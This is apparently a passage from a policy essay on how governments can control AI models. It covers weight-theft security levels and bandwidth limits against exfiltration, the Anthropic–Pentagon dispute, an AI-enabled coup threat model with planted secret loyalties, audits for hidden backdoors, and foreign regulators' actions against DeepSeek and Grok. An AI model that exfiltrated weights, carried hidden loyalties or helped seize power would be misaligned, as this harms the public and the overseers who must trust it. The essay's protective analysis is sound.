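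| Tiered access | Require it, or approve trusted users itself | Applicants must describe their work | Exclude genuine researchers without a well-known employer |
| Filters | Set a standard and test against it | Low, if nobody keeps the text | Block harmless requests |
| Monitoring | Require it and inspect the records | High, because someone stores and may read conversations | Put innocent users under suspicion |
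| Account bans | Order them, or pass names between developers | A shared list follows people from one service to the next | Deprive innocent users of a tool they may need for work |
| Incident reports | Require them and warn other developers | Low, if reports leave out bystanders' details | Bury officials in trivial reports |

**Identity checks** would make misuse riskier for anyone who fears arrest. They would do less against a foreign intelligence service, which can produce convincing documents. They also confirm who opened an account, not who is using it. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on the key's owner would not have exposed them, because the owner was a genuine customer.

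**Tiered access** reserves a model's most dangerous abilities for people the developer or the state has vetted, as the Commerce Department did with its list of approved organisations for Mythos 5. This lets a vetted virologist do work that a filter would block for everyone else, but weak vetting can let attackers in. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

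The figure of 133 million includes all the contractors' exchanges, whether dangerous or not. But an inspector who tested only the public service during those eleven months would have found the filters working. Inspectors therefore need a list of every way to access the model, including those that only staff and contractors use.

**Filters** work best when harmful requests look different from harmless ones. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which researchers asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information that US export law probably restricts. An expert may need hours to decide whether an answer is restricted, and that also depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can falsify. A developer that blocked every doubtful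 answer would make its model useless to many engineers. Just Security therefore recommends strict requirements for the most sensitive technologies and more tolerance elsewhere.

**Monitoring** can reveal a pattern that no single request would, as it did in the espionage case. The difficulty is that attackers are rare. Suppose that a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. A monitoring program catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

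- attackers flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- innocent users flagged: 0.001 × 99,999,000 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged user in a hundred is an attacker. Spending an hour on each flagged account would take one investigator roughly 60 years of full-time work. According to its safety roadmap, Anthropic hopes to automate such investigations by January 2027, starting with suspected cyberattacks. Automation would handle the workload, but a program would still read the conversations of 100,000 innocent people, and somebody would have to store those conversations until it finished.

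A state that monitored users itself would acquire a record of its citizens' medical worries and political questions, which officials could misuse. It could avoid this by leaving the monitoring to developers and having inspectors check a sample of the developers' decisions with users' names removed. The inspectors would look for attackers the developers had missed and innocent people they had banned.

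A government can contribute most on **bans and incident reports**. A developer sees only its own service, so an attacker it bans can open an account with a competitor. A government that received reports from every developer could connect the two accounts and add information from its intelligence agencies. Anthropic has written that, on its own, it would probably find it difficult or impossible to make its models highly resistant to misuse by states. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed a legal framework that counts the theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

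### How long it takes to steal a model

None of these controls would bind someone who had stolen the weights. Kimi K3 is a useful guide to how long the theft of a large model would take, although nobody needs to steal it because Moonshot gives it away. At 4 bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion weights take up:

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 bits = 11.2 × 10¹² bits = 1.4 terabytes

The published file is slightly larger. Copying 1.4 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes now have, takes about three hours, so a thief could finish overnight while the staff were away.

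The hard part of stealing a model's weights is getting access to them. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways to get access, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. One of the cheaper tools was a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. RAND also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

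| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | A capable criminal trying many companies at once |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | An operation that a top cyber power could repeat 100 times a year |
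| SL5 | The same states on their highest priorities | A long campaign against one developer, with a team built for it |

### What developers say about their security

When Anthropic introduced its current security standard in May 2025, it said the standard was meant to protect weights against non-state attackers. That is roughly SL3, though the company uses its own scale. In its 2026 roadmap, Anthropic says it aims to keep its weights "highly protected against most attackers" but cannot promise a specific level of protection against future ones. It recommends that the industry as a whole reach SL4, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the blogger thezvi.

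Developers are unlikely to reach SL5 soon. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements, written with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is intended to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The standard is designed to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A developer would need data centres built like intelligence facilities, a network with no outside connection, and chip security that is partly not yet on sale.

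Anthropic was also studying isolated networks, but said in May 2026 that it doubted they would be feasible within one to two years. It thought powerful AI might arrive within that time. If both expectations are right, there will be a period when states have the strongest reasons to steal a model and developers can't reliably stop them.

### Limiting the data that can leave

Limiting how much data can leave a data centre defends against theft of the weights even if the developer never notices the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, no thief can have taken more than that, whatever the method of attack. Thiergart and colleagues would build the limit into the hardware, so that an attacker who controlled the software could not raise it.

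With a limit of one megabit per second, stealing the 1.4 terabytes would take about 130 days instead of three hours. But the model's answers have to go out over the same connection. A token of plain text takes up about 32 bits, so it could carry about 31,000 tokens a second, enough to serve about 600 people at once if each received 50 tokens a second.

A popular service with a million simultaneous users would need far more bandwidth, about 1.6 gigabits per second, which is enough to carry the weights out in under two hours. A thief who used only 1% of that capacity to avoid attention would need about eight days. The limit therefore works much better for a model that a developer uses mainly for its own research than for one it sells to the public. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The limit would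 also make it hard to train one model across several sites, because developers would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives.

Developers could lower the limit by compressing the answers, since text compresses much better than weights do. Compressing the text to a tenth of its size would allow a limit one tenth as high, and a theft would take ten times as long. A developer could also have its most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the outputs themselves, to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

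No limit on network traffic stops someone from carrying out a drive, so the developer still needs guards and searches.

### Whether the state should keep a copy

A government might argue that it can guard weights better than a company can. Even if it is right, keeping its own copy makes theft more likely, because a thief needs only one. Suppose that the company has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year and the government only a 1% chance, independently of each other. The chance that at least one copy gets out is:

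1 − (0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 6%

The government's copy of the weights is better protected, but adding it raises the total risk of theft from 5% to 6%. The added risk may be higher than 1%, because RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the routes to theft, and several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

The state can do more good by protecting the company's copy of the weights than by keeping a second one. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the best American encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors, and they are unsure whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help. If such help cut the company's risk of theft from 5% to 3%, the weights would be safer, and there would be no second copy to protect.

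State custody could reduce the risk of theft if the government's copy replaced all the others. This arrangement might suit a model too dangerous to sell, but a public service needs copies in many data centres. A government that wants a model for classified work may decide that having its own copy is worth the extra risk of theft.

RAND's assessment mostly assumes that a state trying to steal weights is foreign and working in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own country's intelligence service if that service were willing to use its powers domestically.

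## Preventing misuse by the state that holds control

A government that can require safeguards in a model can usually also order their removal. An inspector who fine-tunes a copy of a model to measure its abilities is left with a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. Officials who may search a chatbot's logs for people planning attacks could also search them for journalists' sources. If they can block a model's release, they can use that power to punish a company that criticises them. In China, developers must already train their models to be politically compliant in order to do business.

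Misuse by the state is harder to prevent than misuse by users or thieves, because the body that would normally enforce the rules is the one breaking them. It is also harder to define, because a state can harm its citizens either by breaking its own laws or by lawfully using a model in ways legislators never anticipated. Both worries were behind a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

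### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the events in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department had its own version, Claude Gov, which Anthropic let it use for analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. The contract terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

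That autumn the two sides began negotiating over a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that existing law was not written for what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

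Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

These threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the other that it was too important to do without. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. It is uncertain whether the Act could have overridden Anthropic's limits. The rules under the Act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply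 an unrestricted Claude. The department could have replied that it already had the model and only wanted two clauses removed from the contract. That reply would have been weaker if the model refused such work, because Anthropic would have had to train a new one. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts did not have to decide the question.

### The blacklisting and the two lawsuits

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation reached the company on 4 March. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, had just written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat,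 but that same morning he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had used two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under each to a different court. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage military purchasing during an active conflict to spare one company a financial loss. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

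The final rulings conflict. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down the designation before her, along with the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

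Some of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

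The judges also read the same events differently. The government first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Judge Lin found no basis for suspecting this. The appeals court gave more weight to the refusals that Anthropic trains into its models, which had stopped government users more than once. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

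The evidence of intended sabotage is very weak. The evidence that a model might refuse a legitimate request is stronger, and a refusal could matter in a war even if nobody meant harm. But the department tests each new model before using it, and it could have stopped buying Claude without declaring the company a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the military and its contractors cannot use Claude in the department's work, while the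 wider bans remain blocked. Congress may settle part of the argument. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a provision in a defence bill, still pending in July, that would forbid designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

### Who should decide what the military does with a model

The department's best argument is about democracy. Americans can vote out a president whose use of surveillance or weapons they dislike, but not Dario Amodei. Congress can ban autonomous weapons, and a company that bans them by contract has made national policy without consulting anyone. Another company might set worse limits. An executive who opposed a war, or owned a business in the enemy's country, could write terms that barred the use of a model in that war. With dozens of suppliers, officers would need to know what each model's terms allowed before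 planning an operation.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals court took this uncertainty seriously and was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that AI carries risks in both directions, but concluded that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance them (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

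The weakness in requiring suppliers to support all lawful uses is that the executive usually decides first what is lawful, and may do so in secret. From 2001 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court approved the programme repeatedly from 2006 onwards. The public learned of it from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. During those years, the government would have told a supplier bound by such a requirement that the programme was lawful.

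The case for Anthropic is that limits on surveillance exist to protect people from the government, so they do little good if the government can remove them by threatening the company that wrote them. If that worked on Anthropic, other developers would learn to build models without such limits, or to keep quiet about them. Anthropic also knew more than the department about how Claude fails, and it could say what Claude can't do reliably without claiming authority over the military.

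Neither argument requires the military to buy a model it doesn't want. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier, and its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy Claude (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk noted. The two sides disagree about whether the government may also punish or compel a company that refuses. On that point Anthropic has the better case, because elected officials can get the capability elsewhere or ask Congress for a law, and both routes are more open to challenge than an ultimatum with a three-day deadline.

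But winning would not have given Anthropic much control. Judge Lin found that it could neither enforce its limits technically nor see how the department used the model. If officials had broken their promise, the company would probably have learned about it from the press. Since other suppliers had accepted the department's terms, one developer's refusal could delay a surveillance programme but not prevent it.

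### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar had described a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people take control of a country, including a democracy. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to process the orders, and engineers have to keep the electricity on. Any of them may refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.
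2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do this work instead. It could operate weapons, watch opponents, break into computers and run ministries.
3. A few people could control that AI. A head of state might openly order systems that obey only him. Someone with access to the training might plant a secret loyalty, which the model could pass on to its successors if it helped to train them. Or the leaders of one project might keep its strongest models to themselves.
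4. Those people could then use it against everyone else, through a military coup, an armed force of their own, or a gradual weakening of courts and elections.

Anthropic's two limits cover two of the jobs in the second step, fighting and watching. Watching is much closer to being automated. Suppose an analyst needs a day to read through one person's purchases, journeys and messages. Profiling all 260 million or so American adults would take more than a million analysts a full year, and any of them could talk to a reporter. If a model could do the same work for a dollar a person, it would cost $260 million and need only a small staff. The working time and the price are invented, but far fewer people would have to keep the secret even if the real figures were different.

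One objection is that most of this technology does not exist. An army of robots would need factories, fuel and repairs, and people would notice it being built, so a sudden military coup is unlikely in the near future. The objection applies less to a gradual takeover, in which a leader already controls the police and mainly needs to find out who is organising against him.

A second objection is that opponents will have AI too. The leading American companies are now close enough in ability that no single group has a decisive advantage. This balance is probably the best protection available, but state control could remove it. A government that merged the leading developers into one national project would complete the third step by itself, even if its aim was safety. Reserving the most dangerous models for approved users has a similar but weaker effect.

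Developers could also train models to refuse orders to help someone seize power illegally, much as officers learn to disobey plainly unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues favour this for military systems. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, and a model that misjudges the situation might refuse to defend a legitimate government during a real coup. The appeals court also treated a model's trained refusals as part of the case for excluding its maker, which complicates this remedy.

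The argument is still a series of possible steps, and there is no example of the whole sequence to learn from. But there is good historical evidence for the first step, and the checks that would guard against that step would also catch smaller abuses.

### Checks on the state's own use

Most of the checks that people have suggested exist in some form, but usually for something other than a government's own models.

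| Check | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separating custody from authority to use | Companies host closed models that their customers use | A civilian body that holds the weights of military models |
| Approval by several bodies | Pentagon reviews of autonomous weapons; court approval for some surveillance | Outside approval before anyone removes a model's safeguards |
| Logs open to courts or legislators | Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see | Complete logs that a judge or committee can search |
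| Published rules for behaviour | Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec | Published rules for government versions |
| Independent audits of government versions | Tests by the department and its cloud suppliers | Tests by a body that answers to neither |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Experiments by researchers and developers | A legal duty to carry them out |

Separating custody from use has a precedent in nuclear weapons. From 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the American stockpile, and in 1948 President Truman refused to transfer it to the military. The military gradually gained custody during the 1950s because officers feared they would not get the bombs in time. Electronic locks later partly restored the separation, since a soldier could guard a weapon without being able to fire it.

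Officials could lock a model in a similar way by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among five bodies, so that any three could restore it. A standard method treats the key as the point where a secret parabola crosses the vertical axis, and gives each body a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two bodies would learn nothing about the key by combining their points. But once three bodies had unlocked the weights, whoever ran the server could use the model for anything. To prevent this, the bodies would need secure hardware that required fresh approval for each new purpose, and they would have to be sure that nobody had kept an unlocked copy.

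**Approval by several bodies** does little to prevent misuse if they all answer to the same person. The officials who review autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's 2023 directive work for the Secretary of War or serve under him. The designation of Anthropic was supposed to have similar safeguards. Regulations called for a risk assessment by the department's intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The department also had to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered, but Judge Lin found that Hegseth's identical notices to the committees discussed none. These failures came to light because Anthropic could afford to sue, whereas a person whom a model had wrongly placed on a watch list might never know they had grounds to.

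Logs of how the state uses AI models would help most against mass surveillance, because a programme that covers millions of people leaves millions of entries. A judge's staff who read a random sample would probably find some of them, but could easily miss a single order to track down a politician. Whoever reads the logs also has to be independent. Inspectors general investigate abuses inside American departments, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's, along with more than a dozen others. A court or a committee of Congress with opposition members would be harder for a president to remove.

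**Published rules** let outsiders notice when a model's behaviour changes. Under the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, the model should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But the company wrote the constitution for its general public models and notes that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. A government could publish the rules for its own versions without revealing any military secrets. A rule such as "This model will not select human targets without an officer's approval" gives an enemy very little useful information.

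**Independent audits** of government versions are not guaranteed by law even in the EU, where inspectors have the strongest powers. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission's access to commercial models does not extend to a defence ministry's use of them. An outside auditor would also need security clearance, which the government grants and can withdraw. To limit the government's control over who audits it, the legislature could appoint the auditors and a court could hear any dispute over their clearance.

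**Audits for hidden loyalties** are the least developed check. Auditors still miss many of the loyalties that researchers plant in experiments. Both sides of the Anthropic dispute have reason to want better audits. Michael warned in the memo that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors that the company put there, while Anthropic's supporters worry about what a government might put into a model it had commandeered. Auditors would look for both in the same examination, which would have to cover the version the government runs, including any training that officials added after the developer handed it over.

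## Models developed and run abroad

Most countries have no leading AI developer to own, inspect or give orders to. Their people use closed models that run on foreign servers. Their officials have no copy of the weights and usually can't make the developer admit an inspector. But they control the developer's access to their market, and much of what they can achieve depends on how much the developer wants that access.

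### What a user state can do

| Measure | Who has to cooperate | How to get round it | Can it make the model safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents or tests as a condition of sale | The developer | Serve the country from abroad without permission | Yes, if officials check how the model behaves |
| Local representative | The developer | Appoint someone with no influence | Indirectly |
| Fines | The developer, or courts where it has assets | Keep no assets in the country | Yes, if paying costs more than complying |
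| Removal from app stores | Apple and Google | Use the website or an installed app | Only as pressure |
| Blocking the site | Internet providers | Connect through another country | Only as pressure |
| Exclusion from public purchasing | The government's own departments | Staff use private phones | Yes, for models whose makers want the contract |

A local representative gives officials a contact, but the law must also assign that person duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative before it offers a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years, answers the AI Office's questions, and must resign if the developer appears to be breaking the rules.

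Internet providers usually carry out site blocking by stopping their customers' computers from finding or reaching the service's address. A customer can get round this with a virtual private network, which relays the connection through another country. Many people already have one for work or for watching foreign television.

Excluding a model from public purchasing is easier to enforce because the government is the customer. Australia, for example, banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from federal government devices in February 2025. The ban protected official data but left everyone else free to use the app.

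### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded on the iPhone soon after its release in January 2025. Data protection regulators in several countries wanted to know what happened to the text people typed into it.

According to Romano, a legal analyst, the companies behind DeepSeek removed the app from Italian stores but told the Italian Data Protection Authority that they had not entered the Italian market and that EU data law did not apply to them. The authority's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) announced on 30 January that the companies must stop processing Italians' data.

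People who had already installed the app could still use it, and the website stayed available. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the regulator then wrote to an association of internet providers, which did not include the largest ones. The regulator could not order providers to block the site. Italian law requires them to block pirated football streams and illegal betting sites, but it had no equivalent requirement for breaches of data law.

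Italy's competition authority had more success by asking for less. In June 2025 it began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users that its answers might be false, and it ended the investigation after the company accepted binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). The Italian Competition Authority (2026) lists a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and a promise to invest in reducing false answers. DeepSeek had previously denied operating in Italy, but was now adapting its product for Italians. However, the warning took little effort to add, and officials would find it hard to tell whether the investment had reduced false answers.

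South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy did. The Korea Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 while the regulator investigated, apparently its first voluntary suspension. As in Italy, the website and installed apps kept working. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) describes the regulator's finding that DeepSeek had sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent. One of the Chinese companies, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had also received what people typed.

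The regulator said about 1.5 million people were affected. That figure may be too high, because it is close to the app's 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count a daily user 30 times. DeepSeek later stopped sending users' text to the ByteDance affiliate, introduced age checks, let people keep their text out of its training data, and published a privacy policy in Korean.

Downloads of DeepSeek's app resumed in South Korea on 28 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that officials had not yet confirmed the deletion of the text already sent to the ByteDance affiliate. They could read the new privacy policy themselves, but they had to wait for the company to provide evidence of the deletion. The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* reports that DeepSeek had appointed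 a local representative in February, yet the regulator's April recommendations still included appointing one.

A German regulator tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked the company on 6 May to remove its app, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. When DeepSeek did none of these, the commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June, using a procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act.

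Both companies refused to block the app, so Germans could still download it at the end of 2025, seven months after the first request. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, says the office will file a complaint with the companies and may then go to dispute settlement. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should judge complicated data disputes at all, and points out that the same app could count as illegal in one EU country and lawful in another.

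None of these regulators was investigating whether DeepSeek would help someone make a weapon. Their cases show how much pressure a government can put on a foreign developer, but they are little evidence of whether that pressure could get dangerous abilities removed from a model.

### Grok and the sexualized images

The 2026 dispute over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was about what the model produced. Grok is built into Musk's social network, X, and in late 2025 and early 2026 users could give it a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress that person. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of resulting sexual images of children at 23,000 or more.

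On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. Malaysia followed the next day. The Vibes reported in *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok* (2026) that Malaysia's regulator had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January, but that the existing safeguards still depended largely on users reporting images after someone had made them.

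xAI had already restricted image generation to paying users, which critics told the Associated Press did not fully solve the problem (Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026)). A subscription makes an abuser easier to identify, but it doesn't stop the model from undressing anyone.

The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X gave it a written list of planned improvements. An Indonesian official called this commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process," in a statement reproduced by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2026). The Indonesian ministry said it could suspend Grok again. xAI promised the Philippines a version adapted to the local market with no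 pornography, according to The News International's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform despite the promises. These might have been old images that nobody had deleted, or new ones that the model should have refused to make. New images would be a worse failure of the safeguards, but either would be a reason for Indonesia to review Grok again.

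The EU was much slower. It opened an investigation in late January and had not finished it by 3 December. Its law regulates the company more closely, since X has to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". An inspector who had read those reports a year earlier could have asked why they didn't cover Grok. The Commission is also under American pressure to enforce the law less strictly. A new EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December, but Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the existing ones.

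### When a block makes a model safer

Blocking a model reduces its use inside the country but doesn't stop people elsewhere from using it against the country's residents. A Malaysian block on Grok would not prevent someone in Brazil from using it to make a picture of a Malaysian student undressed, then sending the picture to her classmates. Similarly, blocking a chatbot in Malaysia would not stop a foreign gang from using it to attack a Malaysian hospital. To prevent either, the Malaysian government needs the developer to change the model or its filters for users everywhere.

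A government can use a block to get such a change, but only if it checks the change before lifting the block. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok after receiving promises, but they could have required a test first. Officials would open ordinary accounts, submit photographs of consenting adults with several hundred differently worded requests to undress them, and restore access only if Grok refused every request. They would repeat the test every month with new wordings. If the requests were a fair sample and Grok refused 300 in a row, officials could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests would succeed.

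A government could test whether a foreign model produces forbidden pictures without having the weights or the developer's permission, because anyone can recognise such a picture. Testing for help with pathogens would work badly, because officials would need specialists to judge the answers and could not see what the model would do without its filters. Conditional access is therefore most useful for harms that are visible in a model's output. A small country can test for these well, but it still has to persuade the developer to care about the result.

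### Why some governments get more than others

Small states gain from adopting one another's rules, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a national filter costs a developer $5 million a year to build and maintain. A developer that earns $50 million a year in the country will probably pay for it, but one that earns $2 million will probably leave or keep serving people there without permission. If ten countries of that size asked for the same filter, their combined $20 million in revenue would give the developer a reason to agree. Song and colleagues similarly advise governments to coordinate demand for AI within their countries, because suppliers prioritise large, organised customers.

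Market size doesn't fully explain whether a foreign developer complies with a country's law. The developer's plans for the country can matter more than its current sales there. Italy has a larger population and economy than South Korea, but DeepSeek told Italy's data regulator that the law did not apply to it and told South Korea's regulator that it would try to comply. The head of the Korean regulator said the company considered the Korean market important, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply* (2025).

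The EU has about 450 million people and can fine companies a share of their worldwide turnover, so it has the strongest position of any user state. Smaller countries sometimes benefit from its demands. If a developer retrained a model to meet EU requirements, people in Kenya would get the safer model too, but they would not benefit from a filter added only for European accounts. xAI's offer of a special version for the Philippines suggests that developers can limit their concessions to the country that demands them.

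### Trade clauses on source code

Some governments have also given up part of their power to inspect. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, forbids a government to demand source code, or an "algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, selling or using software from another member. The rule was meant to stop governments from forcing companies to hand over their secrets in exchange for market access.

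The article has an exception for regulators and courts, which can require a company to preserve its source code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. Canada could therefore examine an American developer's training code after the developer's model helped someone attack a bank. A Canadian law that made every American developer submit its code before launch would be harder to defend, because it would look like the condition of sale that the article forbids. Canada could argue that each submission was a specific examination, or rely on the agreement's broad exception for essential security.

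Weights are probably outside the article, because no programmer writes them. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". The code that runs a model contains such a sequence, and the weights are the numbers it uses. A developer could argue that the steps mean nothing without the numbers, so the algorithm includes both. The text does not settle this, and a government that wanted weights would be wise to say so in its next trade agreement.

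The ban still allows officials to test a model's answers and to demand test results and incident reports. They can learn more from these than from source code. The chapter also exempts government purchasing, so a ministry can insist on access to the code and weights of any model it buys.

The 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan protects source code and algorithms in much the same way as the USMCA. The EU's 2025 agreement with Singapore also protects source code, but it lets regulators and certifying bodies examine the code before or after a product goes on sale, which suits compulsory audits much better. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for a source-code rule in world trade talks to leave more room for regulating technology companies.

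China is not a party to any of these agreements, so none of them would have protected DeepSeek from an inspection. They mainly restrict what American allies can demand from American developers.

### Losing access in June 2026

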